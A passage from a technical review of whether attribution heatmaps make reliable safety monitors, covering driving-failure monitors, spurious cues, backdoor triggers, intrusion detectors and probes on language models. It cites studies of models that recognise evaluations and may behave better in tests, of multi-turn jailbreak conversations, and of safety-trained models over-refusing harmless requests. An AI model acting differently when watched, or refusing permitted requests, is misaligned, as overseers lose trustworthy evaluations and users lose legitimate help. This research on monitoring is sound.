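ThirdEye still caught most failures, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. It also lost much of its apparent advantage over SelfOracle on some kinds of failure and kept it on others:

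| Monitor and test | F3, extreme weather and light | F3, moderate weather | F3, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, 2022 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| SelfOracle, 2022 | 33 | 69 | 69 |
| ThirdEye, 2024 | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| SelfOracle, 2024 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks, 2024 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

ThirdEye beat SelfOracle on faulty networks in both tests. This makes sense because a faulty network driving in sunshine receives ordinary images until it is about to leave the road, so a monitor that uses only the images has little to detect. The heatmaps seem to contain some information about the network that the images lack, but the ensemble detected these failures better than ThirdEye did.

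Computing the heatmaps was also slow. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than ensembles. The ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7, so ThirdEye would have needed between about 0.3 and 1.9 seconds, depending on which ensemble they meant. A car that processes ten images a second has only 0.1 seconds for each. These times are for a CPU, and a GPU would probably be faster.

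### What changed between the tests

Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed scores to the time windows. The first test treated 15 images as one second of driving, although the recordings came from different computers and had different frame rates. Fifteen images cover half a second at 30 images a second, but one and a half seconds at 10. An alarm counted as three seconds early could therefore have come much earlier or later. The second test used each recording's actual frame rate.

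The two tests also set thresholds differently. The first used the 95th percentile for both monitors. In the second, the researchers tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the best, which was the 95th percentile for ThirdEye, the 99th for SelfOracle and the 99.9th for the ensembles. The stricter threshold probably explains part of the rise in SelfOracle's precision from 31% to 60%. Because the researchers chose the thresholds using the failures in the test, the results could overstate the performance of all the monitors.

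The ensembles had more chances to do well because Grewal and colleagues built 30 of them and reported the best three, but tested ThirdEye only in the version that measures change. They also trained new driving networks for the ensembles and kept only those that could complete several laps without a mistake, while ThirdEye and SelfOracle used the original networks. These choices could explain some of the difference in F3 between ThirdEye and the ensembles, but probably not all of it, because the difference is large.

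The results on faulty networks are harder to interpret. The ensembles contained only networks that drove well, so they apparently measured how much good networks disagreed about images recorded while a faulty network was driving. Good networks might disagree because the car is already badly placed on the road. Their disagreement is a useful warning, but it does not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. A company whose networks all learned from the same wrong labels would have no good networks to build such an ensemble from.

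Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, tested an ensemble that had the same defect as the car. They reused ThirdEye's recordings and trained ten networks with each fault. The ensemble caught 22% of the failures caused by faulty networks, while the version of SelfOracle that Grewal and colleagues used caught 79%. For failures caused by weather and light, the ensemble caught 26% and SelfOracle caught 100%.

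Strict thresholds, set 10% above the highest score in normal driving, only partly explain the ensemble's low recall. Ayerdi and colleagues also report AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.42 for faulty networks and 0.73 for weather and light, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for SelfOracle. The weather and light result is surprising because healthy ensembles had almost perfect results on similar failures in the 2024 test. Each driving test therefore supports a different ranking of the monitors, even with the same simulator and type of network.

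Ayerdi and colleagues criticise how much computation ThirdEye needs, but they did not test it. They tested a monitor that needs little computation: it alters the image, runs the network once more and checks how the steering reacts. For example, if the image is mirrored, the steering angle should change sign, and if the contrast is higher, it should stay the same. In the simulator, the contrast check caught 88% of the failures caused by faulty networks. On a small physical robot, the mirror check caught all of the failures, and the version of SelfOracle that had done best in the simulator caught none.

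However, the mirror check also raised an alarm in up to 53% of laps with mild faults that never made the robot leave its track.

### Learning to predict errors from heatmaps

ThirdEye needs no examples of failures, because it only learns what normal driving looks like. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, had earlier trained a second network to predict the driving network's errors. Its input was a heatmap from VisualBackProp, a method that combines a network's activations layer by layer. Its target was the difference between the predicted steering angle and the correct one. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and compared this predictor with one that saw the camera images instead:

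| Steering angle | Unsafe cases caught from heatmaps | Unsafe cases caught from images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The heatmaps helped most on gentle curves and not at all on the sharpest turns. But Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, so the predictor that used heatmaps might have caught more errors only because it raised more alarms. They call the results preliminary and did not compare them with uncertainty estimates, which would have been more useful.

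### Entropy and drift

An alarm can also use numbers computed from Integrated Gradients maps. Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025), in *TriGuard*, use two such numbers to assess image classifiers. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the attribution is spread. They take the absolute value of each pixel's score, divide it by the sum of these values to get a share p, and add up −p × ln(p) over all the pixels. With four pixels, the entropy is 0 if one pixel gets everything and 1.39 if all four get equal shares.

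The second number, drift, is the distance between two attributions for the same image, one computed with a black baseline and the other with a blurred copy of the image. Despite its name, it does not measure change over time. Because the two attributions compare the image with different baselines, some drift is expected even when nothing is wrong.

Mahato and colleagues compared these numbers with how often each of 15 trained models failed on deliberately altered images. Drift had no correlation with the failure rate (r = 0.00), and entropy had a moderate negative one (r = −0.45). The result for drift could mean that it captures something the failure rate does not, as they interpret it, or that drift has nothing to do with safety. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

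The correlation with entropy is weak evidence too. With 15 models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. Most of the correlation comes from differences between the three datasets. The models trained on CIFAR-10's colour photographs had the highest entropy and the lowest errors, but those photographs have more pixel values than the black-and-white images in the other two datasets, which by itself allows a higher entropy.

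Even the direction of the correlation is uncertain. One CIFAR-10 model got 43% of the unaltered photographs wrong, but its listed error on altered ones is 0.00%. The experiment is described in terms of accuracy under attack, not error. If the listed numbers are accuracies, the correlation reverses, and models with more widely spread attributions were easier to fool.

These numbers describe whole models, so they could at most help an engineer choose between models before deployment. Mahato and colleagues did not set a threshold for individual images or count misses and false alarms. An alarm based on entropy or drift might work, but *TriGuard* did not test one.

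### Cheaper signals

Neither test of ThirdEye compared it with a monitor that used only the car's steering commands. Such a monitor needs almost no computation, and a car about to leave the road may well be steering erratically. If this simpler monitor caught the same failures, the heatmaps would be unnecessary.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors that read a driving network's internal activations with monitors that see only its inputs or outputs. For LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around the car, a monitor trained on the activations predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.780, while one that saw only the finished map reached 0.825. For VAD, which plans the car's path, a monitor trained on the activations reached 0.868, while one given the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Advani concludes that predicting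 failures from a network's internals does not show that they add anything to its inputs and outputs.

These monitors did not use attributions, but the same objection applies to ThirdEye, whose heatmaps also come from inside the network. The fact that ThirdEye beat SelfOracle on faulty networks shows only that the heatmaps contain information missing from the camera images. The steering commands might contain that information too.

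*EvoEye* (2026), a more recent driving monitor, doesn't use heatmaps. It predicts collisions in a simulator from signals that a complete driving system produces as it runs. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught more of the dangerous moments than the best competing monitor, by 37.8 percentage points in highway scenes and 29.8 in urban scenes. Half of its warnings came at least 4.2 seconds ahead in highway scenes and 2.8 seconds ahead in urban ones, and each calculation took 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Its false-alarm target is as high as ThirdEye's, so it would need a much stricter threshold for drivers to tolerate it.

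A heatmap alarm could still be worth adding to a better monitor if it caught failures that the other monitor missed. Grewal and colleagues do not expect combinations of ThirdEye and Monte Carlo dropout to beat ensembles, because the combinations need more computation. But they did not test any combinations, and needing more computation does not make a monitor catch fewer failures. Their ensemble of 50 networks still missed 16% of failures three seconds ahead. An engineer could test whether heatmaps help by adding ThirdEye's score to the ensemble's, keeping the total number of false alarms the same, and counting how many of those missed failures the combined monitor catches.

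## Can attributions expose a detector that relies on the wrong cue?

The best evidence that attributions can expose a detector that relies on the wrong cue comes from a study of photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small edge patterns in each region of an image and passes the summaries to a linear model. Both recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds) of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

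Heatmaps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and its rider for the network, but the bottom left corner of the image for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark in that corner. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the watermark out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also labelled a sports car as a horse when they pasted the watermark onto the car's picture. The neural network's output hardly changed when the watermark was removed, so the editing itself had not made the horse unrecognisable.

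Researchers call this kind of model a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face. Hiding the face was the same kind of test as removing the watermark.

### Clustering the heatmaps

People first noticed the watermark by looking at individual heatmaps. This was feasible because the cue was common. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a watermark, someone who looks at ten random ones has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. For rarer cues, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups:

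- The software computes a heatmap for every image in the class and shrinks it to a grid of 20 × 20 values.
- It links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
- It estimates how many separate groups the links form.
- A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the model's strategy makes sense.

The third step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Suppose links join the first of four heatmaps to the second and the third to the fourth. In the simplest version of the calculation, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two separate groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The gap after the second eigenvalue is still large, so the software still reports two groups.

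SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs: a horse and rider, a watermark on an upright photograph, a watermark on a wide photograph, and hurdles at riding competitions. Clustering the photographs themselves showed only one dense group, so the heatmaps contained information about the classifier that was not apparent from the images.

SpRAy also found a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so the software padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed this.

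This is good evidence that attributions can reveal a cue nobody was looking for. But the watermark and the padding both appeared in roughly the same place in many images, and SpRAy compares heatmaps by position. SpRAy would probably be worse at finding a cue that appears in different places or covers the whole image.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

A few successes do not show how often heatmaps miss a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each task, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur in the background.

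They measured each network's reliance on the cue by adding the cue to images the network had put in other classes. A network counted as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of cue and class.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity called SSIM. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For images with the hospital tag, the scores were:

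| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Knees, spurious network | Knees, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

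The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

Some of these false alarms may reflect real but harmless behaviour. A normal network could respond slightly to the tag without changing its answer, and a faithful heatmap would show that response. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives a white tag higher attributions because the tag's pixels are bright. Brightness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plain gradient gave false alarms too.

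Blur was much harder to detect. The Integrated Gradients heatmaps for spurious networks had a similarity to the ideal of only 0.19 for hands, 0.17 for knees and 0.31 for dogs. But the paper's appendix lists different results for hands, apparently on the same measure: 0.49 for blur and 0.62 for the tag. The paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the gap between visible and non-visible cues is uncertain.

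Adebayo and colleagues also considered a reviewer who has only images without the cue. They compared heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on such images and concluded that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue. The results support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest. For the tag, the similarity for Integrated Gradients was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Interpreting that difference would require knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ. A reviewer usually has only one network, with no normal copy for comparison.

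*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. A small example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also shows that even images without the cue can reveal that a network relies on it. A network trained with a marker in the corner of one class's images was 98% accurate on marked test images and 63% on clean ones. Its GradCAM heatmap peaked in that corner for 100% of marked images and 92% of clean ones, probably because the network used the corner to detect whether the marker was present. An ordinary saliency map peaked there for 96% of marked images but only 56% of clean ones. According to the textbook, the tools can catch the shortcut "only if you know to check".

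### Network traffic that cannot exist

A heatmap can also make a cue look important because of how the model responds to impossible inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that look for attacks in records of network traffic. These records have to obey rules. For example, the average packet length can't exceed the maximum, and a connection that doesn't use the protocol TCP can't have TCP flags set.

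Attribution methods ignore such rules when they query a model. LIME changes features at random, SHAP combines features from different records, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline passes through records that are 50% TCP. The highlighted feature may be sensible, but its score depends partly on how the detector responds to traffic that no network could produce.

Suppose a detector uses two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, and raises an alarm only if both are 1. It could compute its output as x₁ × x₂ or as x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂. The two formulas agree on every possible record, because raising 0 or 1 to the 100th power doesn't change it. With a baseline of (0, 0), as in the earlier examples, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ of the credit for an alarm under the first formula, but gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit under the second. An analyst would conclude that the second detector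 relies almost entirely on x₁, although changing either feature to 0 would stop the alarm in both detectors.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the method queries only valid records and the two models return the same information for them. Their version of Integrated Gradients starts from a real training record near the alarm threshold. It moves the numerical features along a straight line, then switches the yes-or-no features one at a time. In the example, with the same baseline of (0, 0), switching x₁ first gives all the credit to x₂ under both formulas. Switching x₂ first would instead give all the credit to x₁. The user chooses the order, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can change how the credit is divided. Their procedure also does not guarantee that every point on the line is a valid record.

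In tests on four collections of network traffic, the choice of queries affected LIME most. Ordinary LIME picked the same top features on every repeated run in six of 12 comparisons. In those six, the version that respects the rules had an average overlap of only 0.575 between runs, so the perfect repeatability depended on how LIME generated its queries. Faithfulness was measured as the correlation between the scores and the effect of replacing features with their averages. This correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. For neural networks, it fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for Integrated Gradients. But replacing a feature with its average can produce an impossible record, so a lower correlation does not prove that the new attributions are worse.

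In another test, an attack altered some features of a record and the software corrected any rule violations. Ordinary LIME ranked an altered feature first in about 6% of cases, and the rule-respecting version did so in about 15%. Even with the latter, an analyst who checked only the top feature would usually investigate the wrong one. El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet measured how often ordinary methods query impossible records, or whether analysts make better decisions with the rule-respecting versions.

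### Planted triggers

Sometimes an attacker deliberately makes a model rely on the wrong cue. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured cross, to some training images and gives them a false label. The model then behaves normally until it receives an image with the trigger.

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, argue that Integrated Gradients and three of its variants analyse such triggers poorly. Their example is a network that mislabels a picture of a tree as a forest when the trigger is in the top right corner, but not when it is in the bottom right. They report that the path-based methods still highlight the trigger in the harmless position because, they argue, the methods miss the relationship between the trigger and the tree.

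This criticism is partly right, because Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish the product from the average in the earlier example. The same weakness matters for the decoys that Kumari and colleagues describe, where only certain combinations of patches cause the wrong answer. But highlighting a harmless trigger is not necessarily an error, because the patch can change the score for "tree" without changing the label.

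Their own method, Xplain, adds noise and a second copy of the baseline to each point on the path. It did better than the four other methods in all 12 comparisons on insertion, deletion and similar tests. Those tests measure whether a method finds influential pixels in general, which is a different task from finding a trigger. According to the printed formula, Xplain's path with a black baseline ends at a noisy image about twice as bright as the original. Its scores may therefore describe the network's response to that image rather than to the original.

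Covering a patch that is already under suspicion is a more direct test than attribution. If the label changes back from "forest" to "tree", the patch mattered in that image. Moving the patch to other positions and pictures would show when it affects the label.

### What people do with heatmaps

Even an accurate heatmap is useful only if a reviewer interprets it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to decide whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They randomly chose who would get a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the median answers were:

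| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the model responds to something the user names in advance, such as a hospital tag. They were the only explanation that led people to reject the spurious model, and only after a warning. SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the median answer for the spurious model from 4 to 3 with or without a warning, so they did make people more doubtful. But a 3 means undecided, and an undecided safety board might still approve a faulty detector.

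Results from more recent studies are mixed. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts with concept-based explanations were right 75% of the time, and those who also had heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time. The sample was too small to rule out chance (one-sided p = 0.09). A separate study in the same paper found signs that lay people trusted the model too much.

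*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor will notice a wrong diagnosis just because a heatmap accompanies it.

Some user studies measure whether people like an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether the heatmaps made them trust the classification. A high rating would show that a heatmap is persuasive, which is a disadvantage if the classification is wrong.

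How a monitor presents its output to a reviewer may matter as much as the attribution method. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI assistance for people checking factual claims. Most kinds improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the claims that the AI judged correctly and had no measurable effect on the others. A monitor could similarly show a reviewer the highlighted passage and ask for a judgement before revealing the alarm score. The study did not include heatmaps, so this approach would need its own test.

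### From a suspicious heatmap to a test

Suppose 20% of detectors rely on a spurious cue, and a reviewer becomes suspicious of 30% of those detectors and 10% of the others. These figures are invented, but they fit the pattern of frequent misses and some false alarms. If the reviewer sees nothing suspicious, the probability that the detector relies on a spurious cue falls only from 20% to 16%. If the reviewer becomes suspicious, it rises to 43%, which is high enough to justify an investigation but too low to reject the detector.

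An engineer should change the suspected cue and count how often the detector's decision changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they sorted their networks. The engineer can add the cue to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it. The test also needs a control, such as an equally large edit elsewhere in the image, because editing can leave marks that affect the model. If adding the cue changes none of 100 randomly chosen decisions, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 3% of decisions on similar inputs, which is an estimate that heatmaps can't provide.

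Changing a suspected cue works equally well when the cue is hard to see in a heatmap. An engineer who suspects background blur can blur the backgrounds of sharp images and check whether the detector's output changes. But the engineer has to think of blur first, and heatmaps are least helpful for that. Test data from a different source can help, because the cue may be absent or may no longer go with the same class. The textbook's network lost 35 percentage points of accuracy on images without the marker, which would have revealed a problem even to someone who had never looked at the corner.

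## How well do attributions work on language models and their safety detectors?

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers called its embedding. Gradient-based methods score every number in an embedding, and the software adds up the scores to get one score per token.

An image classifier produces one score for each class, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, so researchers have to reduce the answer to a single number before they can compute an attribution. For a yes-or-no answer, this could be the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". For a longer answer, researchers often use the average log-probability of its tokens, with each token's probability conditioned on the recorded answer before it.

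Averaging log-probability over the tokens of an answer can hide the words in the prompt that made the model comply. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with 200 tokens, starting with "Sure". One phrase in the prompt raises the log-probability of "Sure" by 4, making it 55 times more likely. It has no effect on the other 199 tokens, which follow naturally once the answer has begun, so it adds only 4/200 = 0.02 to the average. Another phrase affects only the style of the answer but raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, so it adds 0.1. The attribution would rank the second phrase five times higher, even though the model would have refused without the first.

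Most safety detectors for language models are either separate classifiers that read the conversation, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, or linear probes that read the language model's internal activations while it runs.

### Exact scores for a linear probe

A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Like the crude toxicity filter, it is linear, so each activation contributes exactly its value times its weight.

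Attribution methods can agree on an activation's contribution to the probe's score but disagree on how much each word contributes. Suppose two suspicious phrases produce an activation of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is not. With both phrases present, the activation is 1, and a probe weight of 3 gives it a contribution of 3. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each phrase a score of 3, for a total of 6. Integrated Gradients gives each phrase 1.5, because the gradient is zero on the first half of the path from neither phrase to both. Removing either phrase lowers the probe's score by 3.

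Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, use probes to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that a prompt comes from a test. They apply a probe to the activations at every token and average the results. A model that can recognise tests might behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use.

The average splits exactly into one score per token position, but these scores are not attributions to words. The models process text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend on that token and the ones before it, but not on later ones. The probe would give "kill" the same score in "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?". The scores can differ only from "Python" and "person" onwards, and a high score at the question mark could be due to any earlier word.

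An exact breakdown is also only as useful as the probe it explains. On 200 prompts from a different dataset, the AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. Singh and Chaudhary chose the best layers using those same prompts, so the true figures are probably lower.

### Evidence in conversations that went wrong

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* directly tests Integrated Gradients on conversations in which a user gets a chatbot to produce harmful material over several turns, often without any single message that looks dangerous.

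To determine which text counted as evidence, the researchers replaced one user message or phrase at a time with neutral text, such as "the general topic being discussed", kept the other user messages fixed and had the chatbot write its replies again. Another model scored how unsafe the new conversation was. If the score fell by at least 0.40, the replaced text counted as strong evidence, and if it fell by between 0.25 and 0.40, the text counted as weak evidence. The researchers used text whose replacement changed the score by less than 0.15 as examples of non-evidence. They discarded a trial if rerunning the unedited conversation did not reproduce the original exactly.

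They then trained MTAG-Probe to find such evidence. Despite its name, it is a separate text model with 397 million parameters, not a linear probe on the chatbot's activations. It scores each user message and each token in that message.

For comparison, they applied two gradient methods to the chatbots themselves, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, in 146 conversations with a recorded unsafe reply. Integrated Gradients used 32 steps and a baseline of zeros. Both methods explained the average log-probability of the first unsafe reply:

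| Method | Ranking of messages (average precision) | Top-ranked message was evidence (%) | Ranking of characters (AUROC × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 91.5 | 83.5 | 94.4 |
| Gradient × input | 83.1 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0 | 49.5 | 53.3 |

Integrated Gradients was hardly better than chance (50 in the last column) at telling characters in the evidence from other characters. Its average precision for characters was 82.5, but a random ranking would have got about 82.4, because 82.4% of the scored characters were evidence.

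The paper's explanation is that gradients measure how the reply's likelihood responds to small changes, while the labels record what happens when a whole piece of text is removed and the chatbot answers again. The two can differ when several words share an effect or the effect has saturated. This explanation is more convincing for gradient × input than for Integrated Gradients, which was designed to handle saturation.

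### Is the comparison fair?

MTAG-Probe was trained on hundreds of conversations with the same kind of label that the test used, while the gradient methods had no training. It may also have learned patterns created by the labelling procedure. For example, the researchers tested phrases that contained requests as possible evidence and took some of their negative examples from the surrounding context, so a network could do well partly by recognising requests. The score of 94.4 therefore shows that the labels can be learned, but it is little evidence of how faithful an untrained method could be.

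The 53.3 is poor even without comparing it to MTAG-Probe's result, but several features of the test may have lowered it. One is that the likelihood of a reply depends on its exact wording. If replacing a phrase led the chatbot to give equally harmful advice in different words, the likelihood of the original reply might drop sharply while the unsafe score stayed the same. Integrated Gradients would then be right to give that phrase a high score, but that score would count as a mistake under the label.

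The gradient calculation also kept the chatbot's earlier replies fixed, but the replay let them change. A user's second message might matter only because it led to a reply that made a later request seem normal. Replacing the message would reveal this effect, while a gradient calculation that scores only user messages would miss it. Walker and Ewetz tried to solve this problem of indirect links with CAGE.

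The result could also depend on how the test combined conversations. Suppose the evidence and the other text score 0.02 and 0.01 in one conversation, and 0.9 and 0.5 in another. The evidence ranks higher within each conversation, which gives an AUROC of 100. But if the test pooled characters from all conversations before ranking them, as its single total of 15,203 characters from 99 conversations suggests, the evidence at 0.02 would rank below the other text at 0.5, and the AUROC would fall to 75. MTAG-Probe avoids this problem because it was trained to output probabilities on a common scale. Numerical error is another possibility, because 32 steps is few for a large language model.

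A fairer test would delete the words that each method ranks highest and compare the effects. The paper did this for MTAG-Probe but not for the gradient methods. Deleting the top 15% of the user's words and having the chatbot reply again made 84.3% of the unsafe final replies safe. Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% of them safe according to one judging model and 43.1% according to another. Because random deletion works this often, a deletion test without a random control can make a worthless method look good.

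Most of MTAG-Probe's advantage came from choosing the right messages. In a related test, the researchers deleted words without regenerating the replies and checked whether MTAG-Probe's own detector changed its verdict from unsafe to safe. Deleting its top-ranked words changed 48.4% of the verdicts, while deleting random stretches of the same length within the same messages changed 44.0%. Deleting random words changed 11.2%. A simpler method, which masks one message at a time and ranks the messages by how much the detector's score falls, changed 36.8%. This method needs only about nine extra runs for an average conversation, fewer than the 32 steps of Integrated Gradients, and it directly measures how much the detector depends on each message.

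Deleting MTAG-Probe's top-ranked words also stopped 50.6% of Llama Guard's alarms on a separate set of conversations, compared with 17.7% for random words. But Llama Guard flagged only 926 of the 8,057 harmful conversations, so there was no alarm to explain in nearly nine in ten of them.

Training did not make the explanations dependable, either. MTAG-Probe marked evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations that the researchers designed to sound dangerous. A reviewer could take those marks as evidence that a false alarm was correct. When the researchers paraphrased the user's messages, the correlation between their rankings before and after was only 0.42.

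### Words that suggest a test

Singh and Chaudhary also used Integrated Gradients to find the words that lead a model to classify a prompt as a test. They gave 300 prompts to Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium and asked for a one-word answer, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Some tasks appeared in two versions. For example, one prompt presented the probability of drawing a heart as part of work on a tutoring app, and another presented it as a bare multiple-choice question. They attributed the difference between the raw scores for the two answers to the words in the prompt, using 50 steps and a baseline of zeros.

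In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution, much of it on multiple-choice markers and stiff, formal phrasing. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that small models recognise a test by its format, while larger ones rely more on the overall context.

The attributions are only weak evidence for this. A different language model had written the prompts specifically to contain artificial names and test-like formatting, so the high scores for those features are not surprising. The more even spread in the larger model could reflect attention to context, but noisier gradients would produce the same pattern.

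Singh and Chaudhary checked the attributions indirectly, by asking another language model to rewrite 200 prompts using phrases that had pushed the Phi-3 models towards "Deployment". The rewriting changed 48.2% of the verdicts on average. Adding a vector to the model's activations to suppress evaluation awareness changed 27.0% of them on its own and 70.6% when combined with the rewriting.

The rewriting instructions, however, also told the editor to remove test language, replace generic names with realistic ones and imitate settings such as emails. Those instructions might have changed many verdicts even without attributions. The rewrites changed an average of 45.5% of verdicts on four Gemma and Llama models, for which Singh and Chaudhary had computed no attributions, compared with 53.8% on the two Phi-3 models. To show that Integrated Gradients had found the important phrases, they would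 have needed a control in which the editor got the same instructions but randomly chosen phrases.

### What a safety-trained model responds to

Researchers can also use attributions to explain why a training method works. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue that language models judge requests by how dangerous they sound instead of by what an answer would lead to. For instance, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process but help with a harmful request that is phrased innocently. The researchers trained models on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences, then tested them on requests that combined a background sentence, which controlled how dangerous the request sounded, with a question that determined whether an answer could do harm.

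To see whether the model relied more on the background or the question, Wu and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by its embedding and added up the scores for each part. They did this for the first six tokens of the answer, where a refusal usually appears. The question had a clearly higher positive score than the background only in the model trained on consequences. They call this shift one of the key reasons their training works.

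They displayed these attributions as heatmaps and did not test them by intervention. Their behavioural results suggest that the shift made little difference. After consequence training, the share of harmful requests that got past Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose from 26.0% to 53.2%. A model that judged requests by their consequences should have refused fewer of these harmless requests. Training on ordinary safety reasoning gave nearly the same results, 19.5% and 55.0%, without the shift in attribution. But on a separate test of harmless requests, the consequence-trained model answered 70.6%, up from 65.6% before training.

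The same paper shows why a probe and an attribution of the answer can lead to different conclusions. Linear probes on the middle layers distinguished harmful from harmless questions almost perfectly, even when the background was misleading, but the models' answers often did not reflect the distinction. An attribution of such a probe's score would explain how the probe classified a question as harmful, but not why the model answered it anyway.

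Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their probing and attribution analyses show only surface-level correlations and suggest causal tests as future work. One such test would keep the question fixed, change the background, and count how often the model switches between answering and refusing.

### A guardrail that highlights words

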